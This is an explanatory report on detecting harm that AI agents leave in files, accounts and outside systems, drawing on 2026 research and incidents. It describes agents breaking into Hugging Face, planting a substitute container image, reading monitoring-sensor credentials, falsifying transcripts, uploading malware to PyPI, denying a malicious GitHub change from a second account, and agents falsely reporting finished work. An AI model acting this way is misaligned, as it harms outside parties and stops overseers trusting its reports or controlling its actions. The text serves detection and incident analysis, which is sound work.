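# Detecting harmful side effects that appear only in the environment after an AI agent acts

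## What is a side effect in the environment, and where does its evidence lie?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that some of the text it produces triggers actions on computers, accounts or online services. It can edit a file, change a row in a database, send an email or delete a backup. The agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Some of an agent's mistakes do damage in files and accounts rather than in anything the model wrote. An operator who reads only the agent's messages will miss that damage, perhaps for weeks, until somebody needs what the agent broke.

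### How an agent acts, and how little of the result it sees

The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its arguments, for example to delete a particular file. The program around the model, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, executes the call and passes the result back to the model. The model then writes the next call, and the cycle repeats until it writes a closing message instead. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical lengths of 20 to 100 turns per task across four benchmarks, where a turn is one message from the agent, the user or a tool. The transcript of a run, which papers often call a trajectory, contains the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

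The environment state is the condition, at a given moment, of everything the agent can affect. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing and rolling back agent state, covers both local and remote state, so the environment can include both a file on the laptop where the agent runs and a booking in an airline's database.

Write $s_t$ for the environment state at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action the agent takes, and $o_t$ for the observation that comes back. Wang and colleagues use these elements to model agents as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of a decision-maker who never sees the state itself. The agent sees only $o_t$, which shows a fragment of $s_t$. For example, a deletion tool returns a success code, which doesn't show who relied on the deleted file. Sometimes the observation doesn't even show whether the action worked, and an agent that repeats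 the action can send a second payment or email. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li (2026) that frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

Wang and colleagues divide actions into reads, which leave the state unchanged, and state-changing actions. An operator can undo an agent's mistaken read by deleting it from the history, but deleting a state-changing action from the history doesn't restore a database record that the action changed. Side effects come from state-changing actions, though reads can contribute. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads error logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each call looks justified on its own, but the sequence leaks the key.

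### A definition by subtraction

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues named "avoiding negative side effects" as a research problem. Their example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They doubted that a designer could list in advance everything an agent should not disturb, and suggested comparing the future the agent brings about with the future if it stayed passive.

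Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave that comparison a mathematical form, and a simple version of it carries over to software. Let $s_t^{0}$ be the state the environment would be in at step $t$ if the agent had done nothing. Let $D$ list the differences between two states, and let $R$ be the changes that the task required. The side effects at step $t$ are then

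$$E_t = D(s_t, s_t^{0}) \setminus R,$$

that is, whatever differs because the agent acted, less what the job called for. Krakovna and colleagues do not subtract. They train an agent on its task reward minus a scaled penalty for deviating from the baseline, so that breaking eggs for an omelette is worth the penalty and breaking a vase to save a few steps is not. That suits training. Someone who has to rule on a finished run needs a list of changes more than a score.

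Nobody ever observes $s_t^{0}$, so every practical method uses a substitute, and the choice of substitute determines which changes are attributed to the agent. Similarly, $R$ depends on how broadly one interprets an instruction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, therefore specifies the writes that the user has authorised for each task. It counts every other successful write as "collateral damage", apart from a small class of bookkeeping writes. Under this scheme, an agent authorised to move one meeting in a series is not authorised to cancel the series. The benchmark measures whether an agent stayed within its authority, but does not estimate the resulting harm. A side effect is harmful only if it leaves somebody worse off, and some side effects are trivial or even welcome.

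The subscript $t$, the time at which the states are compared, also matters. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Comparing the states immediately shows only that the intact vase has moved, but two steps later it has fallen off the end. A latent effect is a change like this one, which has already been made but becomes harmful only when a later event triggers it. Latent effects are one of several reasons why damage is discovered late.

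### What falls outside the definition

If a model writes instructions for making a weapon, the harm is in the text, and a text filter may catch it. *Agent DoG* (2026), a monitoring framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, distinguishes output failures like this, which involve no tool use, from behavioural failures, which arise from planning and tool use. It classifies the resulting real-world harm separately from both. Side effects in the environment fall under behavioural failures.

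A side effect is also distinct from a failed task. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, eleven models made 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also contained a write the user had not authorised. Much of that figure comes from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the benchmark had no real goal condition to check. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share drops to 4.1%, which is still a poor record for an assistant with write access to a company's calendar. A test that checks only whether the agent did its job would pass these runs despite the unauthorised writes.

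$E_t$ also excludes attempts that changed nothing. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most existing tests for conflating unsafe requests, attempted actions or stated intentions with actual violations. Its verifier reports a violation only when executed actions and observable effects confirm it. That is the right rule for counting damage, but attempts still deserve attention. An attempt to wipe a disk that fails with a permission error is a warning to the agent's operator, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) counts such near misses among the events worth learning from. But the attempt leaves the disk unchanged, so evidence of it has to come from somewhere other than the environment state.

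### Four places to look

The transcript is the obvious source of evidence. It holds the instruction, the order of events, failed attempts and any reasons the agent gave. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that investigators need this material, including the model's written reasoning, and that public incident databases usually lack it. But a transcript records the environment only through the observations $o_t$, and the agent under suspicion wrote much of the rest. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that the flight is booked, but whether the customer has a seat depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

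The operator's system and network logs are a second source of evidence. Operating systems, databases, cloud accounts and network equipment keep these records regardless of what the agent writes. A single tool call can start a script that makes hundreds of changes, and Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent may be unable to see all the logs of the code it runs. Logs also help identify who caused a side effect. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs, which record certain inputs and outputs of an agent, partly because they tie its behaviour to particular users' choices. But logs expire, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that the six-month minimum retention period in the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker built up in small steps.

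An investigator can also inspect the environment state directly. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, judges each run on the actions taken and the workspace left behind. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) illustrates the need for inspection with an agent that emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The transcript looks like routine office work, but the group's membership list, which the agent never opened, includes an address outside the company. Inspection can still miss side effects. In one of the paper's tests, a model with read-only access to the environment could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed, and in another it checked before the effect had occurred.

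The last place to look for evidence is the records of outside parties, such as a bank's ledger, a recipient's mailbox, or the server logs of a company the agent should not have contacted. These records are in principle part of the environment state, but the operator cannot read them, so someone else has to check them and report what they find. Benchmarks also have trouble capturing these effects. *SABER* replaces the internet and third-party services with simulated ones, which prevents real leaks but limits its ability to measure effects further downstream.

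### Five moments, and an example

The timeline of a harmful side effect has five points. The action is when the agent issues the call. The effect is when the change takes hold, which Chen and colleagues define as the point where a side effect becomes durable or externally visible, beyond what the software around the agent can roll back automatically. Detection is when someone notices that something is wrong, and the time from action to detection is the detection delay. Attribution is when someone establishes which agent, and which operator, caused the effect. Notification is when those who need to know, such as the people harmed or a regulator, are told. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Notification can come before attribution, as when a stranger whose server malfunctions writes to an operator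 long before anyone has proved which agent was responsible.

Suppose a company hosts an online shop for a client and tells an agent to cut its cloud storage costs. The agent lists the account's snapshots (copies of a disk saved at one moment) and finds 60 whose names and sizes match those of other snapshots. It deletes the 60 as duplicates and reports success. Forty-nine were duplicates, but the other 11 were the only backups of the client's order database. They matched snapshots of a test database with the same name and disk size. The shop keeps working because it runs from the live disk. On day 23, a few days before the next monthly backup, that disk fails, and an engineer who tries to restore the database finds no backup.

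Under the definition, $D$ contains 60 missing snapshots. The task required removing 49 of them, so the side effect is the loss of the other 11. A file that a colleague uploaded the same afternoon is not part of the side effect, because the colleague would have uploaded it anyway.

The action and its effect both occur on day 0, seconds apart. The effect then stays latent for 23 days. Under the OECD definitions that Ezell and colleagues adopt, it would count as a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) during that time and as an incident from day 23. The engineer detects it on day 23. Attribution takes until day 25 because the agent shares its login credential with a nightly clean-up script, so someone has to match the deletion times against the transcript. The company notifies its client on day 26.

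| Place of evidence | Day 0, just after the run | Day 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The instruction, a list of names and sizes, 60 successful deletion calls, a report of success | The same, if the company has kept it |
| Operator's logs | 60 deletions, each with a time, a snapshot identifier and the shared credential | Also the disk failure and the failed restore |
| Environment state | A working shop and a shorter list of snapshots | No order database and no backup |
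| Outside parties' records | The cloud provider's record of the requests, and a smaller bill to come | The client's order emails and its customers' complaints |

On day 0 the transcript is identical to the one the agent would have produced if all 60 snapshots had been duplicates, because the agent never opened any of them. Chen and colleagues state the general point formally. A mechanism $M$ has access only to a projection $\pi_M(H)$ of the full history $H$ of events, so if a harmful history $H$ and a harmless history $H'$ satisfy $\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H')$, then $M$ cannot reliably distinguish them. Their argument concerns systems that decide whether to allow an action, but it applies equally to anyone looking for damage afterwards. A careful reader of this transcript could fairly object that the agent deleted backups without checking their contents, but the same objection would apply to the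 harmless run. To separate the two cases on day 0, the company needs an inventory from before the run that links each snapshot to its database.

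## Why do some harms appear only after the agent has acted?

The online shop lost its backups on day 0 but didn't find out until day 23, because the agent never looked inside the snapshots and nobody needed a backup until the disk failed. A problem can be discovered late because the change itself happens late or because the change causes harm only later, and the two cases need different checks.

### Late changes and late harms

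Sometimes the environment changes only after the run has ended. Suppose an agent schedules a job to delete old customer records on Monday, and its run ends the Friday before. The records are all still there on Friday, so the harmful difference is missing from $E_0$, the side effects at the end of the run, and enters $E_t$ only on Monday. Someone who checks only the records has to look again after the job has run. But the scheduled job is itself a change to the environment, so a check that covers the scheduler can find it on Friday.

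In other cases the environment changes at once and the harm comes later. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how agents handle what users leave unsaid, includes a user who wants less on-screen motion while editing a video. Agents turned on a setting that affects the whole device. The user's calendar showed that the session would end in two hours, but the agents did not arrange to turn the setting off afterward. Across ten models, agents made no plan to reverse the change in 64% of requests with an implied time limit.

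Looking again the next day doesn't help much here, because the user's needs have changed while the setting has kept the value it had when the run ended. In the notation of the definition, $D$ has stayed the same while $R$, the set of changes the task requires, has shrunk. The shop's backups are similar, since a recount on day 10 would have produced the same short list as on day 0. To catch a late harm, a checker has to determine how long each change should last and who relies on what was there before.

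Seven causes can keep a harm hidden, however it arises. Several often act at once, and the evidence for each tends to be in a different record.

### State the agent never saw

A user asks an agent, in good faith, to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The agent shares all three files in the folder, which have dull names. One of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that HR has stored there temporarily and that only HR and managers may read. Nobody attacked the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) uses this case to introduce violations that depend on facts absent from the agent's context.

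Wu and Gong wrote 60 cases of this sort and 60 harmless counterparts, and kept every confidentiality label out of what the tools returned. Five models, from GPT-5.4 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Rates this high are roughly what one should expect from a test that hides the deciding fact, and they are weak evidence of how often such violations happen in real offices.

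Wu and Gong's comparison of two checkers is more informative. A filter that looked only at content classified 68.8% of the runs correctly, while a checker with access to a graph of the organisation's people, documents and access rules classified 93.0% correctly. Wu and Gong acknowledge that these conditions were favourable, since they built the graph along with the cases. Still, the missing facts usually exist somewhere in a company. For example, the file's audience label and David Liu's role would together reveal the onboarding leak.

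### Changes that act later

Some actions leave behind an object, such as a scheduled job, a memory entry or a cached package, that can cause harm without any further action by that agent. The object may also never have any effect.

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes a separate change to OpenAI's own systems, which an agent began making on July 9. OpenAI's research machines could fetch container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, from a shared cache. The agent got the cache to hold its own image under the name of a trusted one. If the testing system had then started or restarted a container that used the trusted name, it could have fetched the substitute and run it automatically. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence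 that any other workload had fetched or run the image.

This is a clear example of a latent effect, because the change was complete but the harm depended on a later routine event. Because the image's name was unchanged, a list of cached names would have looked normal. To detect the change, a checker would have had to compare the image's contents with the publisher's original. Determining whether anything ran the image requires the cache's download log and a record of what each workload executed, so a finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as those logs.

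On July 19, agents in a separate test found other material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's package cache and used it to regain administrator access.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A rule that applies to single actions can miss their combined effect. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting larger sums to get around it. An agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000. The study tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which are old models by now, so its violation rates are a poor guide to current agents. The example is still useful because anyone can detect the problem by adding up the transfers in the ledger.

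The combined effect of several actions is harder to work out when they pass data through files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

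The revealing record is the file's lineage, meaning the chain of files from which the agent made it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks this. When an agent writes a file $z'$ after reading inputs $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor gives the new file the ancestry $\mathcal{L}$ of all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

The rule is deliberately cautious, since it treats report.csv as derived from the raw rows even if the agent copied nothing from them. When the monitor lacks part of the lineage, it returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. In a test with simulated workflows, it detected 89.2% of 120 violating requests.

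The steps can also belong to different agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), which describes a system for controlling groups of agents, gives the example of a contact's phone number that ends up in calendar notes. If one agent reads the number and another writes it, neither agent's transcript contains the whole flow, so an investigator needs a log that covers both.

### Effects that add up

Late on July 4, an internal package server at OpenAI became unavailable after sustained heavy use by many agents. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 5. This kind of load shows up in the server's own measurements, which combine the load from all runs, but it may be hard to see in any one agent's requests.

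Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, and a note that is harmless when written can cause harm in a later task. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes details from the first patient's records in its reply.

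Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant through a mailbox from Enron, an energy company then heading for collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the assistant had a memory, because the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. A plot of violations over time would therefore not show that memory was to blame, so the researchers used the same 40 requests in every test. They replayed the first $\ell$ interactions of a stream to fill the memory, froze it, and gave the agent the requests. They repeated this after every further 200 interactions.

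Each request also went to the same model without any memory. For a request $x$ and a memory design $a$, they set $U_a(x,\ell)=1$ if a judge model called the reply with memory unsafe and the reply without memory safe, and if the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The violation rate is the average over the set of requests $\mathcal{T}$:

$$q_a(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{Unif}(\mathcal{T})}\left[U_a(x,\ell)\right].$$

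Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. The rate typically rose as memory grew. It reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through old material, but stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that favours recent exchanges. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but also rose. Shuffling the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but did not remove the trend, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

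They also tested agents with access to files and credentials. In one scenario, an agent writes a health-check script and saves a note on how to run it. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes credentials. Across 20 workflows like this, they added up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary developer conversation to the agents' memory. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on one platform and reached 0.30 on the other. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

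These figures don't estimate how often deployed agents leak data. Many of the requests came from a set that had already caused a violation with at least one memory design in a pilot, although a random set showed the same trend at lower rates. The judge also over-reported violations. In a check against human labels, only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it reported were correct, so the published rates are an upper bound.

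Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors inflate the rates equally at every memory length and so can't produce the trend, but that may not be true of every error. The judge sometimes mistook a person's own data for somebody else's. This mistake requires retrieved memory and could plausibly become more common as memory fills up. The credential tests avoid this problem because they search for planted strings instead of relying on a judge, but they cover only 20 workflows, so a rate of 0.10 is two cases.

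To find this kind of harm, an operator needs dated copies of the memory and a log of which entries the agent retrieved for each reply, because the reply alone doesn't show where a leaked detail came from.

### Effects beyond the operator's instruments

During a security test at Anthropic, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it, according to a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* reported that a security company was among those that installed it.

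An operator has no monitoring software on a stranger's computer. Other organisations hold records of what happened there, such as the registry's download log and the logs of the machines that installed the package, but the operator does have a record of the upload. Anthropic found this incident and two others by reviewing its own transcripts of more than 141,000 test runs, a count reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

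### Reports that omit or misstate

A false report needn't change anything in the environment. It lengthens the detection delay, because the operator reads the report and stops looking.

A developer asked a coding agent to fix a program that was reporting missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its routine threw away every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes this case from a collection of real sessions. The agent had changed the code, but its claim about the result was false, and listing the tables in the database would have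 shown this in seconds.

In a separate sample of 435 work reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162, or 37%. The count includes claims that merely go further than the evidence, so not all of them matter equally. When the user objected to such a claim and the agent conceded, sorting out the problem took 4.3 further user messages on average and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

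Omission may be the harder problem because the reader has nothing to challenge. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) found that agents could supply 93.6% of a task's state when asked directly, but a supervisor could recover only 52.0% from their accumulated reports. To learn more, the supervisor would have to know what to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, describes a user who later discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

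Handovers seem particularly risky. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested nine deployed models on scripted tasks. When the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. If one agent in a company passes work to another, both might report a step as complete that neither has carried out.

### Violations that vanish before the run ends

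An agent can also do something harmful and leave the environment looking much as it did before. On July 13, during the break-in at Hugging Face, agents changed one of the company's private code repositories and opened a draft pull request, a proposal to merge their changes into the main code. Opening it triggered an automated job, which sent a signal over the network. According to OpenAI, the pull request was closed, its branch was deleted, and nothing was merged or released. Comparing the main code before and after would therefore show no difference. The evidence that the job ran and sent the signal is in the job history and the network logs.

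Software can often restore an edited file, but *Agents as Software* (2026) treats sending an email or disclosing private information as irreversible. Deleting the email from the sent folder removes the operator's evidence but not the recipient's copy.

Repairing a system can destroy evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that when an administrator restores an old snapshot in ZFS or WAFL, two established file systems, the system discards all later changes, including the traces of what went wrong. The paper's design records what each command changed in a journal that survives a rollback, so users can still inspect the discarded changes.

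### Could a good enough reader infer it all from the transcript?

Someone might object that most of these harms are missed only because the transcript is read carelessly. It contains the upload, the two transfers and the copied invoice rows, and an expert who knows how the tools behave can infer a lot from them. Perhaps the remaining surprises will disappear as models get better at reading long transcripts.

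Some will, but the deleted snapshots already showed where this stops: a harmful run and a harmless one can leave identical transcripts. Suppose that a harmful environment $s$ and a harmless one $s'$ would return the same observations, with the same probabilities, at every step. The transcript $\tau$ is then equally likely in both, and Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(s \mid \tau)}{P(s' \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}.$$

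Reading the transcript doesn't change the reader's estimate of how likely the harm is. Experience can make that initial estimate more accurate. For instance, a reader who knows that HR documents often end up in onboarding folders may reasonably ask someone to check, but they can't determine from the transcript whether this particular folder contained one.

The objection therefore fails in principle for state the agent never saw. It also fails for effects that the operator's instruments can't detect, unless the agent receives information about them. For example, a transcript can record that a package was uploaded but not who installed it. For changes that act later, a good reader of the transcript can often spot the object the agent left behind, but can't tell whether anything has triggered it, because that depends on events after the run.

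When permitted steps combine to cause harm within a single run, the information needed to catch the problem is usually available, but reviewers miss it in practice. Hossain and colleagues showed 20 volunteers a complete log, including the user's original restriction, and they still approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests (32.5%). A second group, given a conventional approval prompt, approved 55.0%. A third group saw the same facts as in the log, reorganised around the action's consequence, and approved 24.2%. After adjustment, the interval for the difference between the log and the reorganised display included zero. The volunteers were unpaid, and a trained auditor would probably do better.

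There are exceptions, such as one of Wu and Gong's cases, in which an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and sends an outside partner a summary of both. The transcript includes every step but not the confidentiality label, so the reader can't tell that the combination was forbidden.

Whether a reader can detect accumulated effects depends on how many transcripts they have. The transcript of a single run doesn't show how much load other runs put on a server. A reader with all the transcripts, including the retrieved memory entries, could detect these effects in principle, but doing so is still hard in practice. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the request and the retrieved entries before the agent replies. It caught 97% and 98% of memory-induced violations on the two synthetic streams, but its F1 scores, which combine recall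 with the share of alarms that are correct, were only 0.69 and 0.57, so many of its alarms must have been false.

The transcript can reveal a temporary violation that a later inspection of the environment might miss, because the agent's calls remain in the transcript after the change is gone. It loses this advantage if a single call runs a script that makes and reverses the change and returns only a success code.

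False reports are also mostly a practical problem, because tool results often contradict the agent's summary. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the earlier record. It reached a macro-F1 of 93% (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports). But the reference labels came from people reading the same kind of record, so the score measures agreement about what the record supports. Current judges can also miss evidence they are given. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a judge that read only transcripts missed 37 of 96 safety violations, and giving it full audit logs did not help in a smaller test.

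Better reading of the records would fix some of those misses, but not the ones where the records lack the necessary information. When Yang and colleagues classified agents' false reports, they had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unresolved because they couldn't tell from the records what state the work had been in.

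## How were the agent incidents of 2026 discovered?

In the summer of 2026, three organisations that test AI agents learned that agents in their tests had attacked outsiders' systems. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, noticed its incident within about three days. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to notice its earliest incident.

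All three organisations were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent has to break into a target that the testers have set up. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off some of the filters used in the public versions. Most of what follows comes from the organisations' own reports, which are fairly candid about what they missed but were written by the parties responsible.

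### Early signals at OpenAI

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another on the internal package server that later failed under their load. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate. One of the first notes asked for a missing file. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using this message board around May 26, and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. Lu and Bengio (2026) conclude in *AI Safety*, a comparison of the summer's incidents, that OpenAI didn't recognise the wider risk at that point.

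On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many machines on a network to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

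The outage alert followed on July 5. This time the investigators found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version. It resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the public internet minutes after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

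People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong on three occasions before the intrusion at Hugging Face began on July 11, but nobody connected the three.

Part of the explanation is that different people knew about different parts of what had happened. Responders found the message board on June 27, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or did not understand its significance. OpenAI attributes some of the difficulty to agent behaviour that doesn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer might treat a note from one agent to another as a curiosity for the alignment researchers, who may never hear about the port sweep.

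The on-call staff may also have thought the port sweep was innocent, since an agent in a hacking test might scan a network as part of its assignment. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, so this is a guess. It would not fully excuse their decision, because by then they had also found the message board, which was not part of the evaluation.

In July, OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. It blocked the vulnerable paths, removed the shared credential from new workloads and reported the flaw to the software's developer. These were sensible repairs, but many agents still had tasks they couldn't solve, which gave them a reason to look for another way out. OpenAI's later reconstruction lists three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. To find them, someone would have had to look in the server's logs.

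OpenAI also had a lot of agent activity to monitor. A Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cited four people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. The claim about volume is still plausible, because the ExploitGym experiments that began on July 8 launched tens of thousands of agents.

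Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarised the technical report by saying that OpenAI had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Failing to act describes June 27 and July 5 better than missing the signs, because the alerts worked and people investigated them, but the investigations didn't lead to a lasting halt.

### Two investigations of the same intrusion

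The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". The company's anomaly detection collects security records from across its systems and uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise. Several of these signals together revealed the intrusion.

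Hugging Face then used analysis agents to reconstruct the attacker's actions from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands, so the company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was weaker before.

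By July 16, Hugging Face knew a lot about what had happened and had reported it to law enforcement, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew which model was behind the attack. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI began its own investigation after its monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls (requests concerning accounts, roles and permissions) at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Agents were attacking OpenAI's internal infrastructure that day, and the alert would not have gone off if they had stopped on July 13. This activity had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered while investigating the attack on its own systems.

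OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. An operator can't rely on a monitoring tool's alarms for long if the agents being monitored have credentials for its sensors.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on a third company's platform. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the breach. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

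The matching credentials were strong evidence but not conclusive, because the agents had collected Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet, and another attacker could have found some of the same ones. OpenAI says the match made a common incident possible. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party storage account, and an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to leave both.

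Hugging Face therefore had a clue to the attacker's identity and might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI using its own evidence. OpenAI had the agents' files and the records of their runs. Each company needed information the other held, but they shared it only because OpenAI had a practical reason to contact Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection that day and disclosed it publicly on July 21.

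OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and about 700 in the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI had detected or investigated the incident, because that was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The explanation of the missed signals therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account.

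METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the record showed one command when another had run. All the falsification it saw was small in scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true, since a log can accurately store the command an agent submitted while the machine runs something else. Either way, an investigator reconstructing such a run should check the transcript against records from the machines the agent accessed.

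### The alert at AISI

AISI had set its agents to break into simulated networks and given them internet access so that they could download tools. It ran the exercise 122 times, with seven models. On the morning of July 28, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the relevant machines.

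Over the following days, AISI reviewed all 122 runs using automated transcript scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between July 25 and July 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI cautions against treating these as 19 separate incidents, because most were part of one agent's sustained effort to get its code accepted. Still, the review found unsanctioned actions in nine runs besides the one behind the first discovery.

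AISI permitted internet access, so an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection instead of Tor might not have set off the alert. AISI acknowledges that general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI is now introducing such monitoring.

Someone outside AISI probably noticed the incident before AISI's monitoring detected it, because AISI ended the run only after a public warning and the agent's response to it. *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (SC Media, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the project's maintainer that the proposed change contained malware. The maintainer refused the change. After the warning, the agent posted a denial and used a second account to support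 it. Willison (2026), in a post on AISI's technical paper, describes a 34.5-hour sequence of events that includes the public warning.

His warning protected the project, but AISI doesn't credit it with starting the investigation. The warning was a public comment on code from an unfamiliar account, and readers had no obvious way to tell that the account belonged to an agent run by the British government.

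### Anthropic's search through old runs

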